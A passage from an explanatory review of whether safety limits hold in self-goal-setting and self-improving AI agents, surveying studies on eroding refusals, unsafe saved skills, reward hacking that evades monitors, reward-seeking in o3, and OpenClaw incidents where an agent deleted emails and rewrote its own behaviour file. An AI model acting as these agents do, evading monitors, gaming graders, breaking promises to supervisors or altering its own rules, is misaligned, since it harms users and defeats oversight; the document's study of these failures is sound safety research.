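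A goal-conditioned policy may generalise to forbidden goals even if it has never practised them. Suppose the robot practises placing the mug everywhere on the counter except in a ten-centimetre strip along the edge. Neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs, so if someone asks the robot to put the mug in the strip, it will probably succeed. Designers can't simply remove this tendency, because it makes using one policy for many goals efficient. An agent built on a language model also starts with abilities from its earlier training, and limiting the goals it sets itself doesn't remove them.

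No experiment seems to have measured this spread by training an autotelic agent with a list of forbidden goals and then testing how well it can achieve them. The closest evidence comes from tests of generalisation like IMAGINE's, in which the researchers wanted the agents to succeed at the held-back goals. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct experiment by training one agent with a restricted selector, a second with restricted relabelling as well, and a third with no restrictions, then testing all three on the forbidden goals. The difference between the first two would show how much relabelling contributes, and any success by the second would come from generalisation or from movements learned for permitted goals.

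Until someone runs an agent, designers should assume that it can do more than its list of goals suggests. They can still control when it uses a skill by checking every goal immediately before it reaches the policy, whether the goal comes from the selector, a user or a larger plan. This takes less effort than preventing the skill from forming, but it fails if someone bypasses the check or if the forbidden behaviour is part of a permitted skill. The agent therefore also needs limits on its actions to prevent the most serious harms.

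### What the extra limits cost

Some limits on actions can help an agent learn. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents in a grid world with lava earned high rewards early in training with few violations. They didn't have to discover the danger by trial and error. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava. However, the shield relied on an accurate model of a very small world, and nobody has such a model of a family kitchen.

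Penalties can easily stop an agent from doing anything. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents with *λ* above 1 never finished their task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and they could then earn no more of the extra rewards. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises specific bad actions such as running a destructive command, found that agents trained on the penalty alone never succeeded in any run, since doing nothing useful also avoids the penalty. It recommends keeping the reward for the outcome and adding credit for following the rules. Without that credit, agents learned to comply more slowly and less reliably.

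This problem is worse for a beginner. In the toy kitchen, cutting the potato puts half of the 12 states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 when *β* = 1. A skilled robot that gets a reward of 1 for neat slices still gains 0.5 overall. A beginner that cuts neatly only one time in ten gets an average reward of 0.1 but incurs the 0.5 penalty every time, so it does better by never practising. Practice is worthwhile only if *β* is below 0.2, but protecting the wine glass requires *β* to be above 0.15. If the robot were slightly clumsier, no value of *β* would meet both conditions.

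Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. A family could then set a small penalty for spoiling potatoes and a large one for breaking the wine glass. This would let the robot learn to cook, but the family would have to tell it which objects matter, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

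## Have safety limits held in agents that learn from their own tasks and experience?

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, so an agent that runs on one starts with some safety limits already in place. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether those limits hold as the agent keeps learning. They mostly found that agents became less safe, often after practising only harmless tasks. However, most of these agents learned from tasks that people gave them, so the results are an imperfect guide to agents that set their own goals.

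### A model that sets its own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reason without any exercises written by people. A single model invents short programming exercises as the proposer and tries to answer them as the solver. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or work out the program.

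The proposer sees a few of the model's earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different. A Python interpreter then runs the program to check that the exercise is valid, and later checks the solver's answer. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *p*, the solver's average success rate over several attempts:

*r* = 1 − *p* if 0 < *p* < 1, and 0 otherwise.

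The proposer gets a reward of 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one attempt out of eight, and 0.5 if it succeeds in four. It gets nothing if the solver succeeds in none or all of them. The proposer therefore gets the most reward from exercises that the model can only just solve, and these get harder as the model improves.

This makes the model autotelic in Colas and colleagues' sense, although its designers fixed the goal space and the test for success, and it can set itself only puzzles about programs. The training raised one coding model's average mathematics score by 15.2 points, although the model had practised only on code. But Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, including one that described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A strange sentence is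 weak evidence of what a model would do, but the researchers took it as a reason to work on safer training.

### Fewer refusals after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for stronger evidence in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave the same harmful requests to four models trained with Absolute Zero and to the original versions of those models. The requests came from HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench, which cover many kinds of harm, and from RedCode-Gen, which covers malicious software. The table shows the percentage of safe responses before and after self-training, except for RedCode-Gen, where it shows the percentage of refusals. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

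| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety declined in all 14 comparisons. It fell by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points on the three general collections, but refusals to write malicious software almost disappeared. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before self-training and one afterward. The exercises contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the self-training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps, so no single bad exercise seems to have been responsible.

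These results don't show that inventing the exercises caused the decline. The experiment had no comparison model that practised for as long on exercises written by people, and earlier research had found that further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Repeatedly rewarding a model for writing code may simply have made it more inclined to write code. The original models also gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests before this training.

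Shao and colleagues then gave the smaller general model brief safety training. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering nearly three-quarters of the loss. If self-training continued, the model would presumably need this safety training repeatedly.

They found a similar decline in two agents whose practice tasks came from software. One, AgentGen, learned from environments and planning tasks generated by a language model. The other, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer through exercises that a separate program matched in difficulty to the agent's abilities. On 140 risky computer tasks, SEAgent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On those involving fake websites that steal personal details, it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. Before training, the agent refused a request to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it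 carried out the request.

### What a closed loop can amplify

In self-play, a model trains on exercises or against opponents that it creates itself. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that errors can grow during this process because nothing outside it corrects them. For example, some systems treat a model's most common answer to a question as the right one. If the model makes the same mistake in six out of ten attempts, the system rewards the mistake and the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

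Absolute Zero avoids this problem because the Python interpreter checks the answers, but it can't check whether the reasoning behind them was acceptable. Yu and colleagues quote the sentence about outsmarting humans and suggest that self-play could reinforce such reasoning over time, but they have no measurements of this. The safeguards they propose, such as penalising unsafe steps in a chain of reasoning and recording where every training example came from, are also untested.

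Their survey found that most self-play research stays within subjects such as code and mathematics, where a program can verify the answers. Few household goals can be verified this way. A program can't confirm that a robot has tidied a counter considerately, so a self-taught household robot would probably depend on a learned judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 examples in which superficial features, such as length or a confident tone, could mislead them. Without written criteria, the judges chose the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time on average. Written criteria improved every judge's accuracy, and the best reached 84%.

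### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

An agent can also change while its underlying model stays the same, as the island agents did by writing notes to themselves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Absolute Zero) studied this kind of learning. The agents completed harmless tasks assigned by people, either on websites or in a simulated household, and stored short lessons from them. Before each new task, an agent retrieved the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and counted how many they carried out.

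All seven language models tested became less safe with stored lessons, on all three collections of harmful instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, carried out 17% of the harmful browser instructions without stored lessons and 23% with them. GPT-4o carried out 37% without them and 50% with them.

A longer prompt can itself make a model less reliable, so the researchers also ran a version that replaced the lessons with general instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful household instructions that agents carried out while learning continuously.

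| Model | No lessons | With padding of the same length | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 22.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

The content of the lessons was therefore the main cause of the unsafe behaviour. Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour and found that most of the lessons were about how to complete a task, with little about when to stop. For example, a lesson about lighting something is harmless in a memory of cooking tasks but becomes dangerous when the agent is next told to start a fire.

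In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly helped the agent put its output in the right format. Without them, it would have tried to follow the harmful instruction and failed. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence, and anything that improved the agent's skills would have made it more dangerous in these cases. This is a particular problem for autotelic agents because they practise to become more competent.

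Safety was still declining in the longest runs, which went beyond 800 steps. Retrieving more lessons at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each lesson was harmless. When the researchers let it store its refusals of 50 harmful tasks as well, it carried out far fewer harmful instructions but began to refuse harmless ones.

Shao and colleagues had earlier found a larger effect in a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder, a much bigger model than those they tested after self-training. After the agent had stored strategies from ordinary software problems over three rounds, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious software, down from 99.4%. Telling it that its memories were for reference only, and that it should decide for itself, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

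Feedback can also teach an agent a bad shortcut. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was offering refunds far too readily. Some of the tests made bad behavior very likely. In a sales test, for instance, the simulated customer was instructed to give a high rating only if the agent lied about the product. The results show how quickly an agent can learn from bad feedback, but they provide little evidence about how often real customers would give it.

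A tool that an agent writes for one task can cause harm in another. In the study by Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the program on medical records, where the program left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The researchers recommended checking tools when an agent creates them and again when it reuses them, but did not test this.

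### One bad request, saved as a skill

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar pair of checks on skills, meaning written procedures that an agent saves and follows later. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup. The agent follows its saved skill and leaks the files, even though the new request contains nothing harmful.

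Mao and colleagues wrote 525 tasks, divided into 25 episodes. Each episode alternates between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones until the agent has faced nine of each, then ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. The software erases everything between tasks except the saved skills, so any lasting change must come from those skills. The researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, and six methods of turning experience into skills. One of the methods worked with only one agent.

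In all 21 combinations, the agent saved at least one unsafe skill. In 19 it retrieved one during the new session, and in 15 it then caused harm. The worst combinations caused harm in about 30% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In the two combinations they studied more closely, harm reached 35.3% after only three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine.

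The researchers measured these rates under attack, using malicious tasks they had built around patterns that had already led to unsafe skills in trial runs, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But an autotelic agent might produce the first harmful episode without an attacker, by relabeling an accident as a success.

The remedy, SafeEvolve, uses a language model to rate the risk of each skill the agent writes and flag any unsafe passages. A second step may delete or narrow those passages but cannot add anything, and the edited version replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk rating. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve puts a mark against every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and it retires any skill with too many marks. A gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, also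 tests each edited skill on a few harmless tasks and suspends doubtful skills before retiring them.

The table compares these with other protections for OpenClaw. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools. Each figure is a percentage of the harmless tasks in the new session, averaged over two methods of learning skills.

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
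|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve clearly reduces harm compared with no protection, but only slightly more than SecureClaw does. Out of 150 attempts each, six were harmful with SafeEvolve, seven with SecureClaw and eight with SafeEvolve-UP, and the agent completed more of its work with SecureClaw than with either of the others. The better argument for SafeEvolve is that the agent retrieved unsafe skills in only 13 attempts, compared with 37 under SecureClaw, so less can go wrong if another safeguard fails. Retiring skills caused most of SafeEvolve's reduction in completed work. Without that step, the agent completed 60.7% of the tasks and caused harm in eight attempts instead of six.

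No protection in the table greatly reduced how often the agent carried out the original malicious tasks. It carried out 66% of them with SafeEvolve and 70% without it.

### When the rules change after the test

A skill can also be safe when an agent learns it and become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that decide whether an action is allowed. The main aim was to make the programs cheaper to run without permitting anything unauthorised. Each series of edits started from a correct program that checked permission before every action. An obvious way to save money was to store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changed.

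After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced a new rule that made permission also depend on a grant held elsewhere, which someone could withdraw without changing the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe, although they had passed every earlier test. The slow original program remained correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's programs still worked correctly.

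Finding the fault did not always stop the program from running. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of two existing systems that keep an archive of past programs and their scores. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because it had scored highly under the old rules, even though the archive contained a correct one every time. When the researchers updated the scores and continued for the same number of edits, all 48 selected programs passed the original tests. However, five were not fully correct on new combinations of events, and three of those five allowed unauthorised actions.

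A system that keeps its current program whenever it rejects all the alternatives can also get stuck with an unsafe one. This happened in 14 cases where the current program was known to be unsafe. Keeping it never restored safety, while going back to the original program always did. The original was also a better starting point for repairs. After six rounds of edits for the same 42 faulty programs, 14 were still unsafe when the edits started from the faulty version, compared with one when they started from the original.

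This is the most encouraging of the studies, because the safeguards didn't cancel out the benefits of learning. With either full testing or a return to an earlier program that passed the current tests, the final programs were all correct and still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the tests. But the researchers had an exact statement of what was allowed, reliable tests and a correct program to go back to. A family has none of these for a robot that invents its own goals. The family could still copy the basic precaution by rechecking the robot's stored goals and skills whenever circumstances change, such as when a guest moves into the family's study.

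### Two reports about OpenClaw

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mostly anecdotes. Sheth and colleagues recount two in *Position*, their paper on the safety of open-ended agents. In the first, which they credit to a 2026 report by Flynn, a user told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. The agent's working memory filled up, and the software that condensed it dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

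In the second case, from a 2026 CrewClaw report, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, the file that sets out how it should behave. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues add that OpenClaw users can now install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent rewrite its own settings, prompts and memory without asking.

Two second-hand accounts can't show how common such failures are, and neither includes a controlled comparison that would confirm the cause. They are consistent with the experiments, in which stored text changed what agents did. In both cases the limit was text that the agent or its software could alter. A confirmation step built into the email program would have survived the loss of the instruction. For the second case, Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself,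 a way to restore an earlier version, and human review of any attempt to change its basic goals or safety rules.

### The missing test of self-set goals

Almost all of this evidence concerns how agents respond to harmful requests, or the harm they do during assigned tasks. It doesn't show which goals agents invent when they are free to choose, and those goals may have little to do with how they handle requests and assigned tasks. For example, a robot might refuse to open a handbag when a visitor asks, then set itself the same goal because it has never seen inside one. Another agent might obey any request, however harmful, but choose only harmless goals for itself, such as inventing soup recipes.

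Szeider's experiments and the island study recorded freely chosen goals, but they gave the agents little to damage and didn't check whether the goals became less acceptable with practice. Yu and colleagues came closer to measuring what tasks a self-teaching model would set itself. They had several models write 1,000 queries each and calculated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the most varied set contained the equivalent of 12 kinds, while one way of using human-written examples raised the figure to 29. The examples people provide can evidently strongly influence what a model proposes. But the researchers measured only the variety of the queries, and the models didn't practise them.

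A direct test would need an environment where damage lasts and which contains things worth protecting, such as private letters, fragile objects and other people's belongings. The agent would choose its own goals for a long time while researchers recorded every goal it proposed, selected, practised and stored, including outcomes it reached by accident that were then relabelled as goals. People who didn't know how long the agent had been learning would judge whether each goal was acceptable. Recording proposed goals separately from achieved ones would show whether the agent had begun to propose different goals or had only become better at achieving them.

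The test would also need comparison agents. One would invent goals without learning from them. Another would practise for equally long on assigned tasks, a control that the Absolute Zero experiment lacked. Others would learn under a limit, such as a value filter or a fixed goal space. Partway through, the researchers could change the situation, as Zhang and colleagues did, perhaps by telling the agent that a bag it had been allowed to open now belonged to a guest.

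Such a test would take a lot of work because bad goals may be rare. If one goal in 1,000 is unacceptable, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would need roughly 23,500 goals from early in training and as many from later to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to two in 1,000. Reading all 47,000 at ten seconds each would take about 130 hours. A language model could do the first reading, with people checking the goals it flagged and a random sample of the rest. The researchers would also have to repeat the test many times, since thirteen identical agents on the same island developed quite different interests.

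## Can any restriction last as agents become more capable?

No experiment has followed an agent's self-set goals for long enough to show whether limits on them last, so the case that these limits will eventually fail rests mainly on general arguments. Some of these arguments apply to every kind of limit, and others mostly to attempts to influence an agent through its rewards.

### Ideals, incentives and acquired tastes

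Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can differ in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is what the designers hope for, which normally includes nobody getting hurt. The explicit incentives are what the software rewards. The agent incentives are drives that a learning agent acquires along the way. In the kitchen, the ideal objective might be a helpful cook and the explicit incentive might be learning progress. The robot might then acquire a drive to break crockery, because breaking things is easy to learn and every new object breaks differently.

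Open-ended search rewards its ideal only indirectly, so the explicit incentive is often just a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which favoured only survival and reproduction yet produced human intelligence. It also gave people proxies for these, such as hunger and sexual desire, which they now satisfy in ways that help with neither.

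This is good evidence that agents can depart from the incentives that formed them. It is weaker evidence that restrictions fail, because evolution only shaped behaviour, making some behaviours more common than others. It had nothing like a filter that rejects goals or a lock on a door. A filter can reject "break the wine glass" whether the goal came from a built-in reward or an acquired taste, although it would have many more such goals to check if the agent had acquired the taste.

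Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every departure as a failure. They argue that much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, exists because humans stopped pursuing reproduction alone. They also suggest that open-ended search may have large-scale regularities that designers could learn to use, though the evidence on whether evolution would repeat itself is mixed. The island agents may be a small example of such regularities, since their goals stayed recognisable even though their runs differed.

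### What novelty implies

An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Sheth and colleagues state this formally in *Position*, using a definition from earlier work by Hughes and colleagues. In simplified notation, let *L*(*t*, *u*) be the average error an observer makes in predicting what the system produces at time *u*, having watched it only until time *t*. The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later time *u*, there is a still later time *v* with

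*L*(*t*, *v*) > *L*(*t*, *u*).

It is learnable if, for all times *t* < *u* < *v*,

*L*(*u*, *v*) < *L*(*t*, *v*).

Suppose a parent watches the robot throughout January and then stops. The parent may predict the robot's February goals fairly well, but novelty means some later month's goals will be harder to predict. Learnability means watching until March would have helped the parent predict April's goals.

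Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety can't be something engineers certify once. Let *R*(*t*, *u*) be the harm that an observer at time *t* expects from what the system produces at time *u*, and let *ε* be the most harm people will accept. Certification fails if there are times *t* < *u* < *v* with

*R*(*t*, *u*) ≤ *ε* and *R*(*t*, *v*) > *ε*.

An inspector might therefore be right to approve the robot's goals for next week but wrong to extend the approval to next year. Both estimates in the formula use what the observer knows at time *t*, so a careful inspector could in principle predict this failure. The formula leaves out a worse case, in which the inspector mistakenly expects next year's goals to be harmless.

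The definition of novelty implies that the system becomes hard to predict, but it doesn't imply harm. A robot that kept inventing new soup recipes could be novel and learnable forever without hurting anyone. Predictable systems can also do harm, as a robot that broke a glass every morning would. When Sheth and colleagues apply the same reasoning to alignment, they acknowledge that alignment failure doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires some notion of human values.

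They also argue, but don't prove, that speed, novelty and safety trade off against one another. This is plausible when people have a fixed amount of time to check goals. Suppose the family can spend an hour a day checking, and a familiar goal takes ten seconds to judge but a strange one takes a minute. Two hundred familiar goals take 33 minutes. If half are strange, checking takes almost two hours, so the robot must propose fewer goals, propose less unusual ones or practise some that nobody has checked. An automatic checker would ease the trade-off if its verdicts remained reliable.

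### Selecting for what the filter misses

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. This applies to a value filter's verdicts. A more capable generator proposes more goals, and more unusual ones, so it will find more of the filter's errors even without searching for them. The effect is stronger if the agent learns from the verdicts.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in language models that learn to cheat at their tasks. Developers can penalise cheating that an automatic monitor flags, but the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, so a monitor that was useful early in training may miss cheating later.

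Throwing away rejected goals without any penalty doesn't avoid the problem. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) compares training to natural selection and notes that training a model only on accepted outputs is the simplest form of selection. LMA3's generator, for example, built new goals from goals the agent had already reached, so a bad goal that passed a filter could be used to build others. The comparison to natural selection has limits, since a model doesn't reproduce, and changing one behaviour can change others that share the same parameters.

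The filter can catch a smaller share of bad proposals even as the robot makes fewer of them. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 proposals, of which 9,900 are acceptable, 90 are obviously bad and ten are subtly bad. The filter accepts 98% of the acceptable proposals, 1% of the obviously bad ones and half of the subtly bad ones. If the next 10,000 proposals contain the same proportion of each kind as the accepted ones, they will include about one obviously bad proposal and five subtly bad ones. The number of bad proposals falls from 100 to about six, but the share that the filter catches also falls, from 94% to 57%, because most of the remaining bad proposals are subtle.

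The outcome changes if subtly bad goals have some other advantage, such as offering more to learn. Suppose the generator reuses each accepted goal of this kind *k* times as often as an accepted harmless one. Subtly bad goals become more common relative to harmless ones if

0.5 × *k* > 0.98,

which means that *k* only has to exceed about two. With *k* = 10 they become about five times as common in each round. If people improve the filter so that it misses 5% of them instead of half, the left side drops to 0.5 and they die out again. The filter wins as long as its miss rate falls faster than the advantage of the goals it misses grows. The calculation leaves out any new kinds of bad goal that the generator invents, which would make the filter's task harder.

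Training can improve judges. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models whose instructions gave them hidden behaviours. After training, it scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. But a judge trained by reinforcement learning is also subject to Goodhart's law. The first two ways of rewarding the auditor failed because it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

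AI can also help correct the agent itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Both experiments favour the judge, but they cover only failures that people could already describe well enough to plant or to measure with a benchmark, which excludes bad goals that nobody has thought of.

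Hu, Ward and colleagues propose a different remedy, called GRAFT. When the monitor detects cheating, the model still learns from the episode, but only by updating a designated set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In tests on small models with simple monitors, deleting these parameters could also remove cheating that the monitor had missed. An autotelic agent may never stop learning, so its designers would have to delete the parameters at intervals and accept some loss of skill each time.

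People can create the same pressure without training anything. *Fixed or just hidden?* also treats choosing which model to release as selection, and mentions that Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public ranking site before releasing Llama 4. If a company kept whichever version of a kitchen robot drew the fewest complaints, it would favour versions that broke fewer glasses, but also versions that hid the pieces.

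### Rules written in old words

A capable agent may form concepts that the people who wrote its rules lacked. Suppose the family's rule is "never look inside a handbag", and the robot learns to work out what a bag contains by lifting it and feeling how the weight shifts. The robot hasn't looked inside, but the owner would object for the same reason they'd object to looking. The rule doesn't cover this because looking was the only method the family could imagine when they wrote it.

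Better sensors raise similar questions. The robot whose camera couldn't detect soap didn't have to decide whether a soapy mug was clean. If its designers add a sensor that detects soap, the family's approved examples may not settle the question, because nobody recorded which of those mugs were soapy. If the sensor also detects bacteria, it may find some on every mug in the kitchen, so that none counts as clean.

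The robot could keep treating cases the same way if it once couldn't tell them apart. That is predictable, but it would allow the robot to weigh handbags. Following the rule's purpose instead would forbid weighing them, but it would rely on the judgment of the robot or its filter. Courts face much the same choice when they apply an old law to a new technology, and legislatures can amend the law afterwards. A family could copy this approach by writing down the reason for each rule, such as "so that guests' belongings stay private", and having the robot ask about cases the words don't clearly cover.

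Asking only works if something notices that the concept is new. IMAGINE's goals were sentences, so a person could spot an unfamiliar phrase on its list. A robot that represents the contents of a bag as a few numbers inside a neural network may never put what it has learned into words. Limits on actions reduce the problem. "Never touch a handbag" rules out both opening and weighing one, but it wouldn't rule out using a sensor that works from across the room.

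### Strategies that work everywhere

Training can also spread a behaviour that the designers never meant to reward. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded a simple policy only for the quality of its actions. An unrewarded trait spread when the researchers made it more common among the good actions, declined when they made it more common among the bad ones, and could do neither when no action displayed it.

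*Physics of RL*, an essay on the same dynamics, uses a mathematical toy model to ask when a language model would learn to think about its reward. Suppose the model reasons about what will earn reward with probability *p*. If it earns *a* on average when it does so and *b* when it doesn't, its expected reward is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If *a* is larger than *b*, training tends to raise *p*. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the tasks by ordinary means, which raises *b* and may close the gap before *p* has grown much.

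The variety of tasks affects which process is faster. If 1,000 practice episodes all concern one kind of task, the skill specific to that task can improve through all 1,000. If the episodes are split evenly among 50 kinds of task, each specific skill gets only 20, but a strategy that works on every task can still improve through all 1,000. The essay uses the term "critical diversity" for the number of different environments at which reward-seeking becomes the faster process. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

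Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

General strategies other than reward-seeking could benefit in the same way. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well. A habit such as checking for fragile objects might spread too if it helped on most tasks. *Physics of RL* describes some of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including that skill at seeking reward develops separately from skill at the tasks. It also notes that a model can earn high rewards without ever representing the idea of reward.

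### Does training produce reward-seekers?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores it) and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model whose goal is to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, so ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking well.

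The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

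| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers. Training on a wider range of tasks may not remove this tendency, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences scores as well as a model with the intended aims.

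*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate this finding on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't refute the result for o3, but it does count against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

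### When the agent writes its own curriculum

These studies used tasks and graders that developers chose. Their results would apply to an autotelic agent only if rewards change its policy, it can represent its own judge, and it can sometimes earn more reward by satisfying the judge than by reaching the goal. The island agents don't meet the first condition because they learned by writing notes. A small policy that turns camera images into arm movements probably doesn't meet the second. Absolute Zero's models had less opportunity to earn reward for bad answers because a Python interpreter checked them. A robot that ran on a language model and practised household goals under a learned judge could meet all three conditions.

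Such a robot would invent varied goals by design, which would favour reward-seeking if the prediction about varied training is right. Its selector might strengthen this tendency. Suppose the judge sees the kitchen through one camera, and the robot discovers that pushing everything behind the toaster passes as "tidy the counter". Its success rate jumps from 10% to 60%, so the formula (1 − *SR*) × *LP* gives the goal a value of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which may be the highest of any goal. Once the success rate reaches 98% and is rising by only two points, the value is 0.0004 and the robot switches to other goals. By then, however, it may have learned that hiding a mess from the camera works for many goals.

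When the reward is fixed, developers can forecast some of these changes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour spreads according to how common it already is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. After the researchers fitted one constant on a single run, the equation's predictions of improvement correlated at 0.79 with the actual results across 318 runs. Using only measurements from before reinforcement learning, the equation also predicted whether different rewards would encourage or suppress a misbehaviour.

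An agent that sets its own goals makes such a forecast harder, because what earns reward depends on goals it hasn't invented yet. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model score its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained it on those scores. All sixty runs started from the same model, but each ended somewhat differently. One version claimed to have feelings, another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another declared its own answer worth full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and the model didn't set itself any goals beyond the scores. But if a robot's achievement functions were as free as these scores, a family could predict little about how it would end up from how it started.

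The same dynamics can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as admitting uncertainty and staying open to correction, and found that the benefits extended beyond the training scenarios. A designer could therefore include a few goals that reward asking permission in every week of a robot's practice. This would shape the robot's goals rather than restrict them, and it would have to compete with whatever else the robot found rewarding.

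### Limits that change with the agent

An open-ended system is learnable by definition, so an observer who keeps watching will predict it better than one who stops, though the predictions may never become good. Designers can use this by retraining the value filter on the robot's latest goals, including a random sample of those the filter accepted, and rechecking stored goals with each new version of the filter. The family would also need to keep judging goals honestly, because a filter retrained only on its own outputs would repeat its mistakes.

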